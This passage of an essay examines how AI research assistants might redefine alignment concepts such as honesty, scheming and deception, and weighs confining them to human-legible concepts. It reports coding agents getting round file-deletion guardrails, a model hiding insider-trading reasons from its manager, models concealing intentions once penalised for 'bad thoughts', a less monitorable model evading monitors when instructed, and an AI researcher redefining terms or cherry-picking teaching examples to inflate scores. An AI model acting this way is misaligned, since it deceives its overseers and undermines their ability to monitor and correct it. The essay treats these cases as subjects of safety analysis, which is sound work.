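Before training, the model is 85, 75, 60 or 100 per cent honest, although its statements are the same in each case. If the developer's policy required a score of 80 per cent for release, the model would pass with A or "either" and fail with B or "both".

The definition also determines which research looks worth continuing. By definition A, method 1 succeeds completely and method 2 achieves nothing. But method 1 raises the number of statements that conflict with the model's actions from 25 to 40, while method 2 brings 25 statements into line with those actions and makes none worse by any of the four definitions. A team that had settled on A would build on method 1, and so would anyone who trusted the team's results.

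None of the four definitions is correct for every purpose. A may be enough for someone who asks a model about history, but a supervisor who relies on an agent's account of what it is about to do needs B. The researcher could defend A by arguing that it is closest to how existing tests such as MASK define belief. Using A would make new scores easier to compare with old ones, but it wouldn't help the supervisor.

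### How people have revised the field's terms

People have been changing alignment's vocabulary for years. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, used "alignment" for the whole problem of developing advanced AI so that running it has good outcomes. In an interview for AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a narrower concept, "intent alignment", which means that the AI is trying to do what people want it to do. A robot that accidentally floods its owner's garden while trying to water it is aligned in Christiano's sense. An AI that willingly helps its owner poison someone may be too, if "people" means the owner.

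A critic in a forum discussion worried that the narrower definition made the problems it left out seem less urgent. Christiano agreed that nobody should use a definition to set research priorities. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes two new words instead. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft" means choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. Without this distinction, an AI researcher told to solve alignment could solve only aimability and report that it had finished.

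The term "scheming" has tended to become broader. According to Bowkis and colleagues, Joe Carlsmith's 2023 definition covered only AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. In April 2025, *AI Behind Closed Doors* applied the word to a system that strategically pursues misaligned goals in secret while pretending to be aligned. A year later, *Scheming in the wild* (2026) defined scheming as covert misalignment, and its examples include coding agents that got round guardrails against deleting files and destroyed important ones. By Carlsmith's definition, those agents were scheming only if they had behaved well in training as a way to gain power. These groups wanted the word for different purposes, so this isn't quite one concept changing over time. But a safety assessment that calls an agent "not scheming" rules out much more under the 2026 definition than under the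 2023 one.

Bowkis and colleagues define scheming as the covert and strategic pursuit of a hidden objective, but even this definition is ambiguous. They write that it "permits" isolated misbehaviour such as reward hacking. This could mean that reward hacking counts as scheming, or that an agent can reward hack without being a schemer. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better. An AI researcher told to estimate the probability of scheming would have to choose between these readings, and its estimate could depend heavily on the choice.

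Researchers also have to choose a proxy for the concept they are studying, and a proxy that suits one definition may not suit another. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Apollo Research used "covert actions" as a proxy for scheming and greatly reduced them through training, without eliminating them. This is fairly direct evidence of less scheming if scheming means covert misalignment. But if it means behaving well now to gain power later, an agent could take fewer covert actions because it is scheming.

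"Deception" has split into several concepts. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (2025) credits Marius Hobbhahn with distinguishing strategic deception in general from deceptive alignment in 2023. In deceptive alignment, a system has goals its designers didn't intend and acts as if it were aligned while people evaluate it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines deceptive alignment more narrowly, requiring that the system pursue a long-term goal it knows people don't want and deliberately disempower them to achieve it. In one simulation, GPT-4 traded shares on an insider tip and hid its reasons from its manager. That was strategic deception, but not deceptive alignment in the narrower sense, because it disempowered nobody.

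*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) looks for deception in inconsistencies between a model's internal knowledge and its outputs. As in the honesty example, a tester has to decide whether A, B or something else counts as the model's knowledge.

These revisions have probably done limited harm, because researchers usually stated their definitions and readers could compare them. *Scheming in the wild* handles borderline cases particularly well. It puts behaviour that is misaligned but not covert in a separate category, "scheming-related", so readers who prefer a broader or narrower definition can redo the count of incidents.

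### Carnap, Strawson and changing the subject

Philosophers call the deliberate assessment and improvement of concepts conceptual engineering. Much of the debate about it goes back to Rudolf Carnap's method of explication, which replaces an inexact concept with a more exact one. In *On Strawson’s Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) sets out Carnap's four requirements. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. It should also be precise, simple, and fruitful, which means it can be used to state many general laws. In Carnap's example, scientists replaced "warmer", which depended on how things felt, with temperature. Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers make the concept precise, and it appears in the gas laws.

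Carnap's requirements don't clearly settle the honesty example, and they might favour a bad answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* reports that he sympathised with Arne Naess's account of precision, in which one expression is more precise than another if it allows only some of the other's interpretations and no new ones. "Belief" allowed at least four interpretations, and each of the four definitions keeps one, so all four are more precise. They also agree on the 60 statements that match both concepts. A and B are simpler than their combinations, and if a model talks all day and seldom acts, researchers can state more laws about A than about B. Carnap's method could therefore favour A without anybody asking why people wanted the model to be honest.

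P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that explication changes the subject instead of solving philosophical problems about ordinary concepts. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Pinder thinks philosophers have made this objection sound cruder than it is. Strawson's point was that ordinary concepts serve purposes that scientific ones don't, so a puzzle about an ordinary concept may not arise for a scientific one. If bathwater feels warm to one person and cool to another, they may wonder whether it is really warm. Learning that it is 38 degrees won't settle this, because that is the answer to a different question.

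McPherson and Plunkett (2024) quote the philosopher Herman Cappelen's general version of this worry, which is that answers in redefined terms give only "the illusion of an answer". The phrase describes the risk in AI-run alignment research well. If someone asks whether a model is honest, the researcher may reply that it is 100 per cent honest because every statement matches either A or B, and the conversation ends even though nobody has answered the question.

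One reply to Strawson is that a revised concept can still serve the old one's purpose. W. V. Quine suggested working out what purposes a troublesome expression serves, then finding another way to serve them. His example was the ordered pair. Mathematicians need the notation (x, y) only to satisfy the condition that (x, y) = (z, w) exactly when x = z and y = w. Kazimierz Kuratowski's definition of the pair as the set {{x}, {x, y}} meets this condition, and so do other definitions, so it doesn't matter which one they use. *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) generalizes this into the rule that a concept survives a revision if it can still perform its function.

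Honesty is harder to define than the ordered pair because nobody has written down everything people want from it. They want to learn facts from a model and find out what it intends to do, and some think lying is wrong in itself. A and B serve these purposes differently. With Quine's approach, the AI researcher at least knows to ask the person who gave the instruction what she wanted honesty for.

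Pinder distinguishes full explication, in which researchers stop using the old concept in the relevant work, from partial explication, in which they introduce the new concept but also keep the old one. Under a partial explication, an AI researcher could use A and B to predict how models behave, while the goal it received, and any claim to have met it, would still be stated in terms of honesty. Someone would still have to relate A and B to honesty, but this would clearly be a separate decision.

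### Tests for a legitimate revision

Medicine has experience with this problem, because a new definition of a disease can turn healthy people into patients. According to *Redefining disease in the age of blood-based biomarkers*, lowering the systolic threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130 mmHg led to millions of new diagnoses. In *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*, Doust, Vandvik and colleagues published the *Checklist for Modifying Disease Definitions* for panels considering such a change. Its questions include how the definitions differ, how many people the change affects, what prompted it, and whether the new definition predicts important outcomes better than the old one. Many of these questions also apply to revising concepts in alignment.

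An obvious test is to check the new definition against settled cases. Before anyone proposed a revision, people would judge clear examples of honest and dishonest statements. They would keep their verdicts from the AI researcher so that it couldn't fit a definition to them. If they had classed the statement about the backup as a lie, A and "either" would both get it wrong.

A new definition need not agree with every settled verdict, however. In a cold park, a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Anyone who insisted that a new concept match every settled verdict about warmth would have rejected temperature. People could accept it because physics also explained why they had been mistaken, since metal draws heat from the hand faster than wood does. Strawson similarly wanted anyone who claimed to have solved a philosophical problem to explain why things had seemed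 otherwise. A definition of honesty that overturns a settled verdict should come with an explanation of the mistake that convinces the people who gave the verdict.

The AI researcher should also disclose every case that its definition reclassifies. When astronomers defined "planet" in 2006, anyone could see that, of the nine planets, only Pluto had lost its status. In the honesty example, readers can work out all four scores from the figures 60, 25 and 15, but "85 per cent honest" hides the choice of definition. Researchers should report results under both the old and new definitions for a while, so that nobody mistakes a change in the measure for an improvement in the model. This takes little work, and it would have exposed the difference between methods 1 and 2.

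Another question is whether the new concept serves the old one's purpose. If people want honesty so that they can rely on a model's reports about its own work, researchers can measure whether A or B better predicts which reports turn out to be true. They can do this safely with weak models but may have to extrapolate to very capable ones.

Finally, people who don't benefit from a revision should have to approve it. Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined 16 publications in which expert panels had reviewed the definitions of common diseases. Ten proposed widening the definition, one proposed narrowing it, and five had an unclear effect. None rigorously assessed the harm a change might do. On the 14 panels that disclosed their interests, an average of 75 per cent of members had ties to industry, typically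 to companies that sold drugs for the disease.

This pattern is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that the ties caused the wider definitions. The study had no proper comparison group of panels without ties, and in the one panel that narrowed its definition, 15 of the 17 members also had ties.

In alignment research, the AI researcher benefits if a new definition raises its score, and its developer benefits if the definition allows a model to be released. Another copy of the same AI would be a poor judge even if it had no stake in the result, because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, agents with the same training are likely to make the same errors. Reviewers could reduce the incentive to favor a definition for its scores by choosing between definitions before anyone calculates those scores.

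These tests apply only to revisions that somebody announces. To catch unannounced revisions, people could regularly have the AI researcher classify a fresh sample of settled cases and check whether its verdicts have changed. The tests also require reviewers to understand A and B well enough to apply them, which will be less likely as the concepts become stranger.

### Why better concepts may be what the field needs most

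Strict tests could also keep out concepts the field badly needs. Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks to him like normal science, from kinds that may be especially hard to evaluate. He is fairly optimistic that people can judge the empirical kind. Inventing concepts seems to belong with the harder kinds, because researchers may have no standard for a concept's value until they have adopted it. If so, people will find it easiest to hand over to AI the work that doesn't change the field's current concepts.

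Another reader of Bowkis and colleagues thought their criticism applied only to a naive form of automation, in which AI systems test the next model without building any theory. This reader hoped that AI systems would create the whole theory of alignment, including any new concepts it required, and do centuries of human work in years. The criticism applies to this hope too, attractive as it is, because someone would still have to judge whether the theory was right, which is an extremely fuzzy task.

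A specialist in testing physical AI systems argued more modestly in the same discussion that people and AI systems can work together to find situations or distinctions that a specification has missed, and that many failures can be checked for routinely once someone has found them. The split in belief would be one example, since nobody would think to compare a model's statements with its actions while assuming that both reflected a single belief, but anyone can do it once they have B.

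Aviation has a precedent. In the 1980s and 1990s, aircraft flew into the ground while their autopilots did exactly what their specifications required. Engineers could have tested the autopilots against those specifications indefinitely without finding anything wrong. Human-factors researchers from outside the field introduced the concept of mode confusion, in which pilots are mistaken about what the automation is set to do. Similarly, a laboratory that refused to let its AI researcher split the concept of belief might report an honesty score of 85 per cent for years without finding out that a quarter of the model's statements contradicted what the model did.

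## Whether AI researchers should be confined to concepts people understand

An AI researcher that splits the concept of belief may learn something important about honesty, but its supervisor may then be unable to check its claims. One way to prevent this is to confine the researcher to concepts people understand. If "understand" covers only concepts people already have, this rule forbids the split in belief and much else the field might need. A more reasonable version allows any human-legible concept, one that a qualified person can learn, apply to new cases and check.

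The rule also has to specify whether it limits the concepts a system thinks in, the concepts it writes down, or the concepts that enter a result people rely on. Each limit needs its own kind of enforcement, and a system could obey one while breaking the others.

### Thinking, writing and results

No laboratory could currently enforce a limit on the concepts a system thinks in. Developers don't choose a neural network's concepts and can't list them after training. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts researchers' disappointing attempts to match combinations of a network's artificial neurons to concepts. Different teams produced different maps of the same network, and a combination that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

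Developers can, however, limit how much a model thinks before it writes. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which pass information through a stack of layers, write a token (a word or part of a word), and start again at the first layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that information can return from a later layer to an earlier one only through the tokens. Any long enough series of steps therefore has to pass through text, called the model's chain of thought. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the alternative of sending the model's internal state, a list of thousands of numbers that people don't know how to read, straight back to the first layer.

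A developer could refuse to build such models, or cap the number of times information loops through the model between tokens. Anyone who could inspect the design could confirm the cap, and testers could measure how hard a problem the model can solve without writing anything. But either step would limit only the length of an unwritten thought, and even a short one may contain a concept nobody else has.

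A limit on writing would cover the system's chain of thought, notes, code and messages to other agents. People or a second model could check these by reading them. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that a language model score the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps a reader would need to reach the same answer). An AI researcher that used the word "belief" in its own sense could still get a good score, because its text might be easy to follow.

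Training could help enforce a limit on writing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, the amount by which knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The method improved monitorability in all three models they had chosen because the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. But informative reasoning needn't use concepts people have. If a model answered yes half the time, and wrote an invented word before every yes and never before a no, the presence or absence of that word would provide one bit of information, the most any reasoning could provide about a yes-or-no answer.

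A limit on results would let the system think and write as it liked, but reviewers would reject any safety assessment, definition or recommendation whose concepts they couldn't apply themselves. In the honesty example, the AI researcher could use concept B (whatever best predicts what a model does) in every experiment. But it couldn't report an honesty score based on B until its supervisor had learned to tell which statements matched B. Compliance could be checked by testing whether reviewers can apply the concepts, so nobody would have to read a network's internals.

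### Readable reasoning in 2025 and 2026

Developers have the most experience with readable writing, because they already use models' chains of thought to look for misbehaviour. In a joint paper published in July 2025, Korbak and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave two reasons why this works. First, models have to write out their reasoning on hard tasks, and tend to do so on easier ones too. Second, people can usually read that reasoning, because models learn from human text to use words much as people do.

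They also warned that this might not last. If training rewards only correct answers, the reasoning text may drift away from ordinary language. Training that rewards good-looking reasoning, or even good-looking answers, may make the reasoning a less faithful guide to how the model decides. New designs may let models reason without text. The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results, and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. It allowed that a developer might accept slightly less monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment.

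OpenAI normally hides the chain of thought from automated graders, the models that score another model's work during training, because of a problem found in one of its earlier studies. When researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts", it learned to conceal its intentions while continuing to misbehave, according to The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private*. However, graders accidentally saw the reasoning during some of the training of recent models. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with its analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

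In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this as reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning will find it harder to hide anything there. Six months later, the company released GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

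OpenAI stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade monitors, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. If those flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, some of the improvement could be due to less revealing reasoning. OpenAI said preserving monitorability was still a core goal, but it also needed ways to audit alignment without relying on the chain of thought.

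A new design may be part of the explanation. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, Astra passes information from a later layer back to an earlier one before it writes a token. A model that runs through 100 layers twice this way might reason nearly as well as one with 200. In one independent test, Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next-best model, so if that model solved 10 per cent of the tasks, Astra would solve about 49 per cent. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded to such concerns by saying that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

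OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text also reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can give models more control over what they write. The researchers acknowledge that these are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will continue to become harder to monitor as they scale. OpenAI now tests monitorability during training and before deployment, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

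Even readable reasoning can mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation in which the UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model check records of another's actions for violations. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the records that contained a violation, and 51 per cent when it also received the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many records this involved or why the monitor did worse, and related models may share blind spots. Reading the reasoning helped in other tests, but this result suggests that a plausible explanation can make a monitor less likely to question an action.

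### The case for confinement

In an October 2026 open letter quoted by Understanding AI, former OpenAI employees Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang argued that the industry doesn't yet know how to develop and deploy models safely if it can't monitor them. Their argument supports limits on both thinking and writing, because they wrote that companies should not go ahead with anything that further reduces monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety.

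A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), a safety case based on monitoring needs evidence that people can understand the model's chain of thought and that the model can't cause a catastrophe without one. If a new design undermines either claim, the developer has to find another argument.

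Familiar concepts also help people find errors they weren't looking for. Korbak and colleagues report that developers who read chains of thought have noticed flaws in their own tests, such as questions whose answers the model had memorised. An AI researcher's notes should help in the same way. If the AI writes "counted as honest because it matches the neutral answer", a reader can object that the model acted on a different assumption. The reader would have nothing to object to if the AI wrote only that the statement scored 0.8 on an unexplained variable.

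Bowkis and colleagues' worry about safety arguments that people can't evaluate supports limiting results, in particular, to concepts people understand. So does the problem of rebinding. If the AI researcher restates its goal in terms its supervisor doesn't understand, she can't tell whether it is still her goal and has no basis for correcting it.

### What confinement could cost

Confining AI researchers to concepts people understand would lose some results. Even after lessons in AlphaZero's concepts, the grandmasters disagreed with it on more than half of the new puzzles, so a chess program confined to concepts they had mastered would presumably play worse. Astral Codex Ten's post on neuralese argues that the written scratchpad is a bottleneck because language is slower and shallower than thought.

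Sometimes the only cost is the money spent on extra computation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. The smaller model uses more computation, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A laboratory could reasonably pay this for safety work and decline to pay it for routine programming.

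A more serious objection is that a strict rule could lead AI researchers to use familiar words for unfamiliar concepts. Korbak and colleagues concede that a model could in principle use words with completely different meanings from ours, though they think current models mostly don't. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim wanted new words for machine concepts so that people wouldn't mistake them for human ones. A ban on unfamiliar terms would encourage that mistake. If reviewers rejected every report that mentioned concept A (whatever best predicts what a model says when nobody is pressing it), training on their verdicts could teach the AI researcher to write "belief" instead. The report would be easier to read, but its readers would be more likely to misunderstand it. A laboratory should therefore require the AI researcher to announce new concepts and should not penalise it for having them.

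Competition is another obstacle. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were more alarmed by the precedent than by Astra's design, because they expected other companies to copy it and go further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become more common until developers agree on safety standards, according to Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. Competitive pressure is a good reason to doubt that one company alone would keep to a rule that puts it at a disadvantage. It doesn't show that the rule is wrong, and it is also a reason to apply the rule to every company.

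The last objection is that making much stronger systems safe may require ideas that no person understands. Carlsmith agrees that building a superintelligence safely probably requires a deep understanding of it, including a lot of conceptual progress. But he doesn't think people need to have this understanding themselves, because they needn't be the ones building the system. If he is right, a permanent ban on unfamiliar concepts could stop the most important research. A ban may do much less harm at first. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI researchers as good as the best human experts without major conceptual advances that nobody can test. People could then confine those researchers to concepts people understand while deciding whether to trust them, and reconsider the restriction afterwards.

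### Judging the work or the process behind it

People can sometimes rely on a result without understanding it, if they know enough about where it came from. In his April 2025 essay, Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can check the physics or find out who wrote it. Most people can only do the second, which works well enough if the writers are professors in the field.

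Extra effort doesn't always make it possible to judge an output. Carlsmith thinks a giant team of workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, would be poorly placed to judge a new piece of string theory, even if the job were split into many small questions and the workers listened to AI systems debate the considerations. String theorists might be just as poorly placed to judge research by an AI far better than they are. He expects research at the level of top human experts to be substantially easier to evaluate.

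People would evaluate the process by studying how an AI behaves where they can check its outputs, then trying to predict whether it will be equally reliable where they can't. New concepts weaken this kind of evidence. Even if an AI researcher has produced 500 correct results in familiar terms, a result that depends on a new definition of honesty may not resemble any of them. A scheming AI could also behave well wherever it expected people to check. Carlsmith concludes that if evidence about the process might not be robust to scheming, the evaluation of outputs has to compensate.

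Limits on how an AI researcher thinks and writes mostly preserve evidence of how it reached its results, while a limit on the results themselves preserves people's ability to evaluate them. A laboratory that uses an AI whose reasoning is harder to read therefore has more reason to insist on results its reviewers can check.

People don't always have to understand a concept to evaluate it. Carlsmith's example is relativity, which people could judge by its predictions. An astronomer could measure the positions of stars in photographs of an eclipse without knowing what curved spacetime was. Similarly, if the AI researcher claims that concept B predicts which of a model's reports will turn out to be false, its supervisor can count the false reports. She needs to understand B when a claim depends on B being the right thing to care about, as it does when B is used to score honesty. A limit on results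 could therefore be fairly narrow, covering the concepts used to state a goal or to claim that it has been met, but not those that only help to make predictions in familiar terms.

### Translation, with tests on new cases

A laboratory could require the AI researcher to translate the concepts that such a rule covers into terms its reviewers already understand. The translation of B might be "the model acts as if its statement were true". Reviewers would take new statements, look at what the model did next, and use the translation to decide which statements matched B. They would then compare their verdicts with the ones the researcher reaches using the original concept.

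If the verdicts agreed in all 60 randomly chosen cases, the reviewers could be 95 per cent confident that the translation and the concept differed in fewer than one case in twenty. To show with the same confidence that they differed in fewer than one in a hundred, the reviewers would need about 300 cases without a disagreement. These figures apply only to cases like those sampled, so the reviewers should also deliberately include some difficult ones. For example, a model that reports a successful backup and then makes another copy may be treating the backup as unreliable, or it may have instructions to keep two copies of everything.

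Reviewers should apply the concept to the new cases the same way the research did. If the AI researcher measured B with a program, the reviewers should run that program. If they asked the researcher instead, it could answer using the translation, and the test would compare the translation with itself.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* suggests training another model to translate reasoning that people can't read into text they can monitor. The translator could handle far more material than people can. But it might learn to write whatever its readers find plausible, like the human simulator in the diamond-vault example, so people would have to test it in the same way.

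Some concepts may also have no usable translation. For example, some entries in the mathematical library MathLib would be astronomically long if written out in primitive terms. Reviewers could not read such a translation, let alone apply it to 300 cases.

### Teaching people the concept

If a concept is too complicated to translate, people may still be able to learn it, as students learn physics by building each idea on earlier ones. Teaching takes longer than translation, but a reviewer who has learned a concept can apply it to cases that nobody included in a test, and may notice when a result looks wrong.

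The main difficulty is the time it takes to learn new concepts. If a result depended on 40 of them and each took two days, a reviewer would need 80 working days, or nearly four months, before she could check research that an AI system might have finished in a weekend. The laboratory could save most of this time by teaching her only the concepts in the goal and the final claim. If there were three of those, she would need just over a week.

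If an AI researcher chooses all the examples when it teaches its supervisor a new concept, it can leave out the ones that would reveal a problem. It might teach A as "what the model really believes", using only statements for which A and B agree. The supervisor would then pass any test made up of similar statements without discovering that A can differ from what the model acts on. Someone else should choose the test cases and look for ones where the new concept and the nearest familiar one give different answers.

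Learning a concept well can also change how a reviewer thinks about the goal. After months of working with A, she may come to treat A as the meaning of honesty. A laboratory could guard against this by keeping some reviewers who have not learned A and asking them to judge the same behaviour in ordinary terms. If the two groups disagreed, the laboratory would know it had a question about values to settle.

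### What a proof checker certifies

Formal proof lets people rely on a conclusion without following the reasoning behind it. Carlsmith is optimistic about empirical alignment research and also about work that people can evaluate by formal methods, though he thinks formal methods play a smaller part in empirical research.

A proof checker, such as Lean's, confirms that every step of a formal proof follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If the checker has no bugs, any theorem whose proof it accepts follows from the axioms. The checker does not confirm that a definition matches the ordinary meaning of its name. It would accept the same proof if someone replaced "backup" with "velm" throughout.

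Reviewers can therefore ignore unfamiliar concepts that appear only inside the proof. But they have to read the theorem and follow its definitions back to terms they already understand.

For example, suppose an AI researcher writes a program that frees up space on a disk, and its supervisor wants proof that the program never deletes a file that has no backup. Let S be the set of files on the disk before the program runs, D the set of files it deletes, and c(f) the contents of file f. The researcher supplies the following:

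- Definition: a file f has a backup if there is a file g in S with c(g) = c(f).
- Theorem: every file in D has a backup.
- Proof: take any file f in D. The program can delete only files that were on the disk, so f is in S. Since c(f) = c(f), we can choose g = f, and f has a backup.

Every step of the proof is valid, and a proof checker would accept a formal version. But the definition allows a file to be its own backup, so the theorem would hold even for a program that erased the whole disk.

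The supervisor might correct this by adding the condition that g ≠ f. But if the disk contains two identical copies of her thesis, each is a backup of the other, so the program can delete both. The definition has to require that g is in S but not in D, so that one copy survives. Even then, a copy on the same disk counts as a backup, though it would be lost too if the disk failed. Whether that matters depends on what she wants backups for.

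She could catch the original mistake by asking whether the theorem would still hold for a program that deletes everything. It would, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that her files are safe. However, this test may miss the problem with the two copies of her thesis. With the condition g ≠ f, the theorem fails for a program that deletes everything if any file on the disk has no duplicate, so the corrected definition appears to work. To find the remaining flaw, she has to understand the definition well enough to think of a case where it fails.

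Honesty is much harder to define formally than a backup is. Even if someone could define concept A formally and prove that a model's statements always matched it, the supervisor would still have to decide whether such a model was honest. Proof is more useful for parts of a safety claim that people can define precisely, such as which files an agent can change.
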